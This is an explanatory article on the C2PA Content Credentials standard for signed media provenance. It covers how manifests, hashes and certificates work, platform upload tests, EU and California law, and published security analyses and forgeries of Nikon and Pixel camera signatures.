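# C2PA and Content Credentials: signed provenance records for digital media

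## Where Content Credentials came from and how they work

A Content Credential is a cryptographically signed record attached to an image, video, audio file or document. It describes the file's provenance, meaning who or what made it, when, and which edits followed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the open standard for making and checking these records.

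Such a record has become more useful because image generators can now make convincing pictures without a camera. Analysts can search the pixels for traces of synthesis, but the result is a guess, and it becomes less reliable as generators improve. C2PA instead has the device or program that makes a file record what it did and sign the statement, so that later viewers can read the file's history rather than infer it. In *Content Credentials Explained*, C2PA (2025) presents this as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection and concedes that it is not a cure-all for misinformation.

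### Origins

In November 2019 Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) to let creators claim authorship and audiences see a file's history. Microsoft and the BBC led a separate effort for news, Project Origin, in which publishers would attach signals to their reports so that audiences could tell whether a copy was intact. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which had built secure photo capture for smartphones, formed C2PA to merge the technical work. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) said that the CAI and Project Origin would both continue, focusing on adoption, prototyping and education.

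C2PA writes the standard. The CAI, still led by Adobe, promotes it and maintains the open-source tools that many companies use to implement it. A Content Credential is the signed provenance record, although C2PA also uses "Content Credentials" as a name for the whole technology.

C2PA circulated a draft of its technical specification in September 2021 and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2022 (C2PA, 2022). Early versions let people and organisations sign, but since version 2.0, of January 2024, the default scheme has covered certificates for hardware and software, so a signature identifies a camera model or an editing program rather than the photographer. Version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, sets out the full mechanism (C2PA, 2026). It added support for live video and plain text, as C2PA announced the following month (C2PA, 2026). The latest version, 2.5, appeared in October 2026.

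### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The standard relies on three older tools. The first, a hash function, turns any string of bytes into a short number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. C2PA permits SHA-256 and two functions that produce longer hashes, SHA-384 and SHA-512.

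Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who computed it. A digital signature adds that information. The signer holds two linked keys, one secret and one public, and uses the secret key to sign a particular message. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to make new ones. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message.

That doesn't establish whose key it is. A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, stating that a public key belongs to a particular holder. A second authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to a root that the checking software accepts without further proof. Browsers identify websites the same way, using the same certificate format (X.509). C2PA keeps its own list of accepted roots because it considers deciding who may issue provenance records a different problem from identifying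 a website.

### From the shutter to the signature

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software builds a manifest, the signed unit of a credential. Every credential has at least one manifest.

It begins with assertions, each a single statement about the file. C2PA defines about twenty standard kinds and lets companies add their own. An ordinary manifest must include two kinds, a list of actions and a hard binding, which links the manifest to the file's contents. The list of actions must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. The camera records "created", along with its make and model, its GPS position and a thumbnail of the scene. An image generator would also record "created", with a field for the type of source, and could attach the user's prompt.

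C2PA's rules divide the assertions in a manifest into two lists. The signer is responsible for "created" assertions but not for "gathered" ones, which the software received from elsewhere, such as a caption typed in by the photographer. A viewer who sees a place name in a signed record therefore needs to know which list it came from.

The second required element is the hard binding, an assertion that holds a hash of the image file and so ties the manifest to those exact bytes. In a JPEG, the manifest sits inside the file, ahead of the image data, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover the manifest that contains the hash. C2PA avoids this circularity with an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the hash skips. The camera reserves a blank block for the manifest, records where the block starts and how long it is, and hashes everything outside it. It then fills in the block without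 changing its length. C2PA suggests 25 kilobytes of initial padding for the signature alone, because the signature's exact size can't be known in advance.

Exclusion ranges can cover more than the manifest. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), a signer using the simplest kind of hard binding may also leave out the ordinary metadata that cameras and newsroom software write elsewhere in the file, so someone can later correct a caption there without breaking the binding. C2PA says signers should include metadata in the hash where they can, and should use a single exclusion range where possible so that attackers have fewer places to insert material. Signers must also make sure that changes to the excluded bytes cannot alter how software interprets the image. A validator, the software that checks a credential, reports additional exclusions with an informational code, not as a failure.

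The claim comes next. It lists the assertions with a hash of each, and includes the name of the software that compiled it. The camera signs only the claim, but this one signature protects every assertion because the claim contains their hashes.

If the camera has an internet connection, it then requests a trusted timestamp from a time-stamping authority. The authority receives a hash derived from the signature and returns a signed statement of the time. A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, whereas a timestamp lets a validator confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. The timestamp proves that the signature existed by a certain moment, but the image and the scene it shows may be older. If there is no connection on the bridge, the newsroom can add the timestamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired. The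 camera can also include the time from its own clock in the signature, but C2PA treats that time as unproven. Software should also store evidence that the issuer had not revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it before its expiry date.

The finished structure is a chain:

image bytes → hash in the hard binding → hash of the hard binding in the claim → signature over the claim → timestamp over the signature

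A forger who repaints the water level changes the image bytes, which then no longer match the hard binding. The forger can compute a new hash and write it into the hard binding, but then that assertion no longer matches the claim. Correcting the claim breaks the signature. The forger can only sign the new claim with another key, so the certificate names either a different signer or a signer that no recognised authority vouches for. This protection depends on the forger being unable to get the camera to sign the altered picture, an assumption that attackers have since challenged.

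### The crop

At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard. The program leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, which records that the program opened an existing file and cropped it. The second manifest also contains a new hard binding for the cropped version and an ingredient assertion that points to the camera's manifest. An ingredient can be a parent, like the original photograph here; a component, like a clip in a longer video; or an input, like a prompt to an image generator. The file now contains both manifests, and the most recent is the active one.

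When the editing program adds the photograph as an ingredient, it has to check the camera's credential and store the result in the new manifest. Someone who has only the cropped file needs that stored result because they cannot repeat the whole check. They can still verify the camera's signature and see the full scene in its thumbnail, but the camera's hard binding refers to bytes that the file no longer contains. Validators therefore test only the active manifest's binding against the image, so anyone who trusts the camera's record of a cropped picture is also trusting the editing program.

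An editor may want to hide something, such as the exact GPS position. C2PA lets later software redact an assertion from an ingredient's manifest if the new claim records the removal and the type of assertion removed. Software may not redact the list of actions or the hard binding. Redaction is relevant to privacy reviewers' concerns about identifying data in manifests.

The newspaper then publishes the file, either unchanged or with an added "update manifest" that records the publication. This manifest has no new hard binding because the picture has not changed.

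### What a validator reports

C2PA defines three states for a manifest. It is Well-Formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is Valid if, in addition, nobody has modified it since signing, the signature verifies, and the signer's certificate was in date and has no recorded revocation. It is Trusted if the certificate also leads back to a root that the validator accepts. For the published bridge picture, the validator returns success codes such as `assertion.dataHash.match`, `claimSignature.validated` and `signingCredential.trusted`.

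If someone changes one pixel and saves the file with the old credential still inside, the image's hash no longer matches the hard binding, and the validator rejects the manifest with the code `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` (the wording varies with the kind of hard binding). The code is the same however much the image has changed. It doesn't prove that anyone edited the picture, because attaching the wrong manifest to an untouched file has the same effect. C2PA advises applications not to display the contents of such a manifest, or to display them only with a warning. If someone opens the altered file in a compliant editor and signs it again, the new manifest can be valid, with the earlier failure preserved among the ingredient's results. Viewers can learn of that failure only if the application lets them see those results.

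Removing the credential, by contrast, may produce no error. The validator searches the file first, then checks for a link supplied by the web server, an address in the file's ordinary metadata, or a neighbouring file with the extension `.c2pa`. A dead link produces an error. If the validator finds neither a credential nor a link, it has nothing to validate, and the standard has no failure code for this. The picture then looks like any file that never had a credential. Partial removal is more likely to be detected. Deleting the camera's manifest while keeping the editing program's leaves a pointer to a missing manifest, which the validator reports as `ingredient.manifest.missing`.

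The last case is a signer who is not on the trust list, such as a hobbyist who writes a camera app and issues its certificate himself. All the hashes may match, but the validator cannot trace the certificate to an accepted root, so it returns `signingCredential.untrusted`. This means that the validator cannot establish who signed the file; it is not evidence of forgery. The specification's definitions allow a manifest to be Valid but not Trusted, although its step-by-step procedure requires the validator to reject the claim at this point. Users may also add other trust lists or keep a private address book of signers they know, so the same file can be trusted in one tool and untrusted in another.

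### Soft bindings and durable credentials

When a website shrinks or recompresses the bridge picture, the file's bytes change, and the hard binding fails just as it would after a malicious edit. Much ordinary processing also removes the manifest altogether. C2PA addresses both problems with a soft binding, which identifies a picture by its content and can still match it after the bytes change.

Either a fingerprint or an invisible watermark can link a file to its manifest after the manifest has been stripped out. A fingerprint is a set of values computed from the content itself, so near-duplicates give similar results. It adds nothing to the file. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that software hides in the pixels, and it can carry an identifier or a reference to a manifest. Both methods require a copy of the manifest to be stored elsewhere. A newspaper, for example, would deposit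 its manifest in a searchable database, called a manifest repository, before publication. When a stripped copy turns up, a tool reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint, queries the repository and retrieves the history. C2PA calls a credential that can be recovered in at least one of these ways a Durable Content Credential. In practice, the term usually means a combination of signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint.

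Content Credentials and watermarks have nearly opposite strengths, though people often speak of them as interchangeable. Content Credentials use signed metadata, which can hold a full editing history and be checked exactly. This metadata is stored alongside the image data, so any program that rewrites the file can drop it. A watermark is part of the image itself and can survive recompression, but it holds very little information, and a detected pattern is not in itself a signed statement by anyone.

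A soft binding can recover a lost manifest, but it does not restore the hard binding. The manifest retrieved from the repository describes the original file, so its hash will not match the viewer's copy. The match may also be wrong, because fingerprints are not unique. For reasons like these, C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. The viewer gets a likely history and perhaps a thumbnail to compare with the copy by eye.

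### The trust list and the Conformance Program

Everything above depends on which certificates a validator accepts. C2PA specified an official trust list in version 2.0 in January 2024, but for more than a year it had only an interim list, which it managed internally. The Conformance Program, launched in 2025, replaced that arrangement. In slides for the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, Quinn (2025) described the program's goals as moving the industry to the 2.x specifications without needless disruption and adding time-stamping authorities to the trust lists. The interim list stayed open to new certificates until 31 December 2025.

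The program covers products that create or check credentials, as well as the certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that they meet the specification and a set of security requirements. Successful products go onto a public list, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* directs readers to an online register, the Conformance Explorer. An authority that satisfies C2PA's certificate policy can have its root certificate added to the trust list. A separate list covers time-stamping authorities.

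A signing key in a camera's protected chip is harder to misuse than one in an ordinary file on a laptop, but a signature alone doesn't show which was used. C2PA therefore assigns a security level, also called an assurance level, to products that create credentials. The requirements cover how a product protects the signing key, the environment in which its software runs, and the content and assertions on their way into the manifest. According to C2PA, the certificate authority examines the product's architecture and the implementation's current security state before it issues a certificate. It then writes the level into the certificate, where a validator can read it. Security researchers have found a good deal to criticise in how certification works in practice and in how validators handle revocation and timestamps.

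### What the standard claims

C2PA claims less than the word "authenticity" in its name suggests. The specification's glossary defines authenticity as a property of content whose provenance data and hard bindings a validator can confirm have not been tampered with. A picture can have this property without being authentic in the ordinary sense of truthfully representing what it appears to show.

Content Credentials make tampering detectable as long as the credential stays with the file, the hash covers the altered bytes and the signing key remains secure. They cannot prevent removal, because anyone who has the file can delete the credential data from it. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence against a picture's authenticity, at least while most pictures have none.

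The third limit is that Content Credentials, according to C2PA, do not establish whether the provenance data is true. A successful check means only that the record is well-formed, intact and signed by a party on a known list. Some critics think even that much is not yet secure in practice. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), by Golaszewski, Krawetz, Sherman and colleagues, advises against relying on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Even if every component works, the photographer could stay at home, display a generated picture of a flooded bridge on a good monitor, and photograph the screen. The camera would correctly record that it had captured an image at that time and place, and a validator would report the manifest as Trusted.

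## Who uses Content Credentials, and whether they survive an upload

Most cameras still don't sign their photographs. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer model that did, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony added signing to two of its α cameras in March 2024, and Canon added it to the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II in July 2025. Nikon followed with the Z6III in August 2025 but soon suspended the service because a user had got the camera to sign a forged picture. Google's Pixel 10 brought signing to phones in September 2025. Ten months later, when the iPhone didn't sign photographs, the blogger Goedecke described the Pixel 10 in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* as the only phone that did so by default.

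As of late 2026, the only capture tools C2PA's Conformance Program had certified were phone software, such as Google's Pixel Camera and the Guardian Project's ProofMode. It had certified no dedicated cameras. Leica's certificates are on C2PA's interim trust list, which is now closed, while Sony and Canon keep their own lists. A tool that trusts only certificates on C2PA's official list may therefore report a genuine Canon photograph as untrusted.

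Signing can also cost money. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* requires a $24.99-a-year licence and, as of December 2026, covers only still images. The camera records depth information, which offers partial protection against someone photographing a screen instead of a three-dimensional subject. Sony states that its reports do not verify claims about what a photo shows.

### Generators and publishers

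AI companies have adopted the standard more readily, partly because signing is easier for them. As Goedecke points out, an online generator can sign every file on the company's own servers, whereas a camera's signing key is on a device in the user's possession. Adobe's Firefly began attaching credentials in March 2023, OpenAI's image generator in February 2024, Google's Gemini in August 2025 and Grok's image tool in April 2026. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but this figure doesn't show how many files carry a credential.

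Meta has a seat on the C2PA committee, but in May 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern at reports that the company was applying the standard inconsistently, even to the output of its own AI tools.

Publishers, by contrast, want to show that their material is real. On 6 October 2026, the UK government announced a trial lasting a few weeks on some of its digital content, so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm that an item came from an official source (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). A week later, broadcasters met in Tokyo for a summit on media provenance. Kodera (小寺, 2026) reported from the summit in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that the focus had shifted from hoping to expose fakes with signatures to working out how to sign real material, and used the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster as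 a leading example. Broadcasters want an unbroken record from the lens to the viewer's screen, but they are a long way from having one. Sony released the first camcorder that signs video, the PXW-Z300, in 2025, and Adobe Premiere supports the standard, but the specialised programs newsrooms use to edit their reports do not. Kodera's list of tasks for broadcasters includes measuring how many credentials survive their own workflow.

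### Upload tests

Outside newsrooms, a credential helps most viewers only if the platform showing them the picture reads it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms in October 2025 with a clip generated by Sora, OpenAI's video app. Reporters confirmed that the clip's credential named OpenAI and generative AI, then posted the clip with each platform's default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and its wording ("Altered or synthetic content") did not mention AI. None of the eight kept the credential or let users see it, although TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. One clip is not enough to estimate a labelling rate, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight platforms lost the credential.

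A much larger test, also from October 2025, was the first audit by Indicator, an online publication about digital deception. It covered 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

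Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, using more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results varied with the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload. Some failures began before the upload, because Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from meta.ai. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

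*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. On 21 September 2026, the researchers asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools offered only one of the two, so the test produced 17 files. The researchers first examined each file with the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool, detectors from OpenAI and Google, and a metadata reader. Eleven files had a credential that Verify could read. Four more had metadata marking them as AI but no readable credential, and the two from Luma had only a visible watermark. The researchers then posted the files from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (videos only) and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

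| Platform | All files labelled | Files with a readable credential labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |

Rijsbosch and colleagues present 61% as the rate for content with standard provenance signals, but that figure includes seven uploads of Luma files, which had no machine-readable signal. Without them, the rate is 34 of 52, or 65%. The right-hand column, recounted from their file-by-file results, is the fairest measure of how platforms treat Content Credentials in particular, and it is more favorable to the platforms.

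A platform may recognise one company's credentials and miss another's, even though both follow the same standard. X does not disclose its detection methods, but every file it labelled had a credential from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI or Runway. It did not label the files with credentials from Adobe and CapCut. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files and Runway's. Instagram labelled all eleven files with credentials, though six of its 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description. Instagram and YouTube each also labelled a Luma file that had no credential, so they presumably have another means of detection. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026.

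Before deleting the posts, the researchers downloaded what they could and examined it again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors look for, including Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where the Verify tool could read it. YouTube did so for some posts. A platform can therefore read a credential, act on it and discard it, so that anyone who reposts the downloaded file shares it without the credential.

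Seventeen files are too few to establish a platform's general labelling rate. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, Instagram's 14 of 17 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 96%. The audits are also hard to compare. Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's images in March and 82% of these files in September. The choice of generators does not explain the jump, since Instagram labelled all five of the September files that came from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Either Instagram changed its system in those six months or the two teams uploaded their files differently in some way that mattered, and the results do not show which. A larger gap is that all of these tests used AI-generated material and none included a signed photograph from a camera, so they provide no direct evidence on whether platforms would show a press photographer's credential.

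### Labels on real posts

Rijsbosch and colleagues separately studied posts in circulation, which, unlike files in an upload test, may never have carried a signal. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms using 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", related to risks that EU law singles out, and the other five were about AI. Three of the researchers annotated a sample of 500 posts. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was generated or manipulated, looked realistic, resembled things that exist or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic.

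Among the 400 posts found through the risk keywords, the annotators identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an AI label. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count appears to include labels that creators added through the platform's own menu. The annotators coded a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They also disagreed on about one post in six and settled those cases by discussion.

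The 33% and 61% figures measure different things. A low rate on real posts could mean that platforms ignored credentials, creators removed them, or the tools never attached any, and an outsider cannot tell which from the published post.

Meta has since put more pressure on uploaders to label AI content. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content when it detects that the creator has left off the label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook is also limiting the reach of unlabelled AI content. Both measures still depend on the platform detecting the content.

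### Why credentials disappear

Platforms re-encode uploads, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that re-encoding may not preserve provenance metadata. Software that decodes a picture and writes a new file keeps the manifest only if programmed to. A screenshot captures only what is on the display, so it doesn't include the manifest.

Storage is another reason. Goedecke estimates that a manifest takes up tens or hundreds of kilobytes, a substantial fraction of the size of a typical image, and that this adds up to many petabytes on a large platform. Moving manifests into separate files does not help much, because someone still has to store them.

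A platform could avoid stripping credentials by signing a new manifest for the re-encoded version, as the newspaper's editing program did for the crop. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by a Microsoft team (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform a file, and that they let users download the full record. TikTok's labelled downloads suggest that a very large platform can sign what it serves, although in that case TikTok was recording its own label.

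Soft bindings recover less than the term "durable" suggests. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a validator might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, assuming that the generator had signed the file online and stored copies of everything. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file still had a valid manifest whose hash matched, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched. The second case covers a file that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. Recompression breaks the hash match, so confidence drops to low. The Microsoft team advises validation tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. If tools did this, a soft binding would do little for someone who sees a recompressed picture in a feed, though it would be more useful to an investigator.

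### What a missing credential tells a viewer

Goedecke argues that signing only AI images is pointless, because anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can remove the signature. On this view, a missing credential becomes suspicious only when nearly every camera signs its images. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly concludes that a platform can deter removal only by treating a missing credential as suspicious, which requires genuine content to carry credentials too.

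If forgers always strip the credential and a share *r* of genuine photographs reach viewers with theirs intact, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − *r*). Goedecke reports that the image-analysis site FotoForensics sees about 600 signed images, nearly all AI-generated, among the 900,000 it processes each year. People choose what to submit there, so this isn't a representative sample of the web, but with *r* below one in a thousand, the odds hardly change. They would double if half of genuine photographs arrived with credentials, and rise tenfold if 90% did. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence of fakery today, but it would become useful evidence before almost everything is signed.

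*r* is measured on photographs as they arrive. If every platform behaved as the eight did in The Washington Post's test, *r* on those platforms would be zero even if every camera in the world signed its photographs.

The argument is weaker in a closed channel. If a government signed every video on its own website, an unsigned video there would immediately seem odd, regardless of what happened on TikTok. The argument also doesn't affect the value of a credential that is present. A label on an honest or careless upload still informs people, and platforms applied such labels in a majority of cases in the September test. It could also be harmful for viewers to distrust unsigned media too readily. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of such media as signing spreads, and give the example of citizens who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools.

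### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The September upload test fell inside this grace period, so a tool that left out machine-readable marks was not necessarily breaking the law.

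The Act does not require Content Credentials. Its recitals mention metadata and watermarks among the possible methods, and the obligation applies only as far as is technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 encourages signatories to consider relevant standards for describing a file's origin, and IPTC (2026) interprets these as including C2PA. Article 50(4) separately requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to visibly disclose it, but the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may include a large share of social media users.

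Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve the marks. The EU regulates platforms through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large ones to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines treat labelling as a clear expectation around elections, but the Act does not directly require it.

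California has passed a law that limits when platforms can strip provenance data. Since 2 August 2026, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* has required AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a public tool for detecting it. From 1 January 2027, an amendment, AB 853, also covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, tell users about it and let them inspect it. They also may not knowingly remove such data where keeping it is technically feasible, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

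How much this changes will depend on what counts as feasible for a platform that re-encodes billions of files. Young and colleagues see a different problem in the wording, which could also cover unsigned metadata such as the date field in an ordinary photograph. Anyone can edit that field, so a platform that displayed it might pass on false information.

The rules apply to device makers last. Cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must offer a hidden disclosure in what they capture, switched on by default. Phones and cameras that people already own can keep taking unsigned pictures.

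## Security analyses and forgeries: what a valid credential proves

A credential is only useful if forgers can't make one that looks the same. The most thorough outside test so far is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by researchers from the US National Security Agency, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They released it in April 2026 and revised it in June. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program.

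They built a formal model of the specification and analysed it with CPSA, a program that looks for flaws in cryptographic protocols. CPSA starts from what one participant has observed, such as a validator accepting a file, and works out every essentially different sequence of events that could have led to it. It assumes an attacker who can intercept and rewrite messages but can't break the underlying cryptography. If the camera and the validator end up with different values in one of those sequences, the design is flawed, even if every company implements it correctly.

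On the team's reading, C2PA makes only two security claims: that validators can detect tampering with the credential, and that they can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. The team calls the second "weak file integrity" and adds three goals it considers essential for any provenance system. The signing device and the validator should agree on the timestamp. Validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict on a file. A change to any part of the file, including its ordinary metadata, should be detectable. The team concludes that C2PA meets none of the five.

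### Dates, places and revoked keys

A trusted timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. Anyone who has the file can therefore replace the timestamp, and both the signature and the new timestamp will pass the checks. The team did this to a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement from one can make an old picture look recent but can't make a recent one look old. Someone could still use this to pass off last year's flood as this week's, although a capture date among the camera's own assertions might reveal the change. The team suggests putting timestamped evidence inside the signed assertions instead.

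Changing the location is even easier. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts GPS data in an exclusion range so that people can remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the coordinates in a Pixel photograph and opened it in ProofMode's validator, a certified product, which accepted the file and displayed the false location. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* proposes using additional signatures to handle privacy removals. C2PA doesn't guarantee the integrity of excluded bytes, so this attack defeats the researchers' stronger goal, not C2PA's own. But a viewer who sees a place name beside a valid signature has no reason to suspect that the signature doesn't cover it.

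Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

The team's harshest finding concerns revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, for privacy reasons. A validator that does check may only query the issuer about one certificate at a time, since the specification forbids the older method of downloading a list of all revoked certificates. The researchers think this is the wrong choice even for privacy, because a query about a single certificate reveals more than downloading the whole list. In practice, a forger can keep using a compromised key after the issuer has revoked it.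 Someone with a working key can sign any claim about any file, which defeats all five goals.

This is a failure in the formal sense that an attack exists which the system was supposed to rule out. It doesn't mean that a random signed picture is probably forged, and a forger still has to get control of a key first.

Certification ought to catch some of these problems, but the team says the Conformance Program relies largely on what companies report about their own products, examines neither source code nor product behavior, and sets no security requirements for validators. This appears to conflict with C2PA's account that certificate authorities examine a product's architecture and security before issuing certificates, though that account concerns the products that create credentials. The program was also in its first months when the team studied it.

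Google adopted some of the team's suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, who co-wrote the analysis, had already publicly criticized the standard, but others can check the team's demonstrations of an altered date and location.

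### The Nikon forgery

The revocation problem had already come up in practice. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a regular contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6 III, which merges several shots into one picture. In this mode, a camera with a Nikon certificate would accept an image from a different camera and sign the result as if it had taken the picture itself.

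Horshack's first forgery was a photograph of a screenshot, so a sceptic could have dismissed it as a version of photographing a screen. He then generated an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane and had the camera sign it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the signed result as a one-to-one digital copy of the AI image. Horshack did not need to extract the signing key, because the camera's software failed to distinguish between pixels from its own sensor and pixels that someone had supplied.

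Nikon suspended its authenticity service within days, in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect those already in cameras. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. Despite that headline, the revocation seems to have come well after the announcement. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates it to November 2025 for the camera in Horshack's demonstration.

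Nikon revoked the certificates but couldn't make other companies' software act on the revocation. heise's *Photo news* noted that other verification sites still accepted the forged pictures. More than six months after the revocation, the Maryland team tested the forged image in two certified validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit apparently reached the correct result for some other reason.

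### The Pixel forgery

Google's Pixel Camera app was a harder target than the Nikon camera, whose case could reasonably be blamed on one careless feature. Lynch and Hanna (2025) reported in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's Conformance Program, and that Android was the only mobile platform that could currently reach it.

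On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a valid credential identifying it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted a video on YouTube, which the site labelled "Captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) explains what went wrong.

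Google requires evidence that nobody has tampered with a phone before issuing it signing credentials. The phone sends an attestation, a signed report that covers, among other things, whether it started up with the manufacturer's software and has the latest security update. This catches people who replace the operating system in the ordinary way. It does not reliably catch someone who starts the phone normally and then exploits a flaw to take full control, because everything in the report is still true.

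The signing key stayed in the phone's secure chip throughout, and Buchanan says that even full control of the phone doesn't let an attacker extract it. But the attacker doesn't need to extract it, because the chip signs what the operating system sends it and can't verify whether the data came from the camera.

Buchanan says he reported the problem to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. By his account, Google's only visible response came later the same day, when the "Captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video. He assumed someone had removed it by hand, and he replaced the video with another.

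Buchanan thinks the weakness can't realistically be fixed on Android. Google can patch software flaws, but at the time a public exploit worked even on fully updated Pixels, and governments and phone-forensics companies keep other exploits private. There are also cheap attacks on the memory hardware, which updates usually can't fix, although Buchanan's own hardware attack stopped working on an inexpensive Samsung phone after a security update switched on an extra protection. His argument is therefore stronger for phones already in use than for all future ones.

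Few people will break into their own phone to fake a photograph. But one person who has done so can sign pictures for anyone who sends them in, so people without the skill can produce forgeries too.

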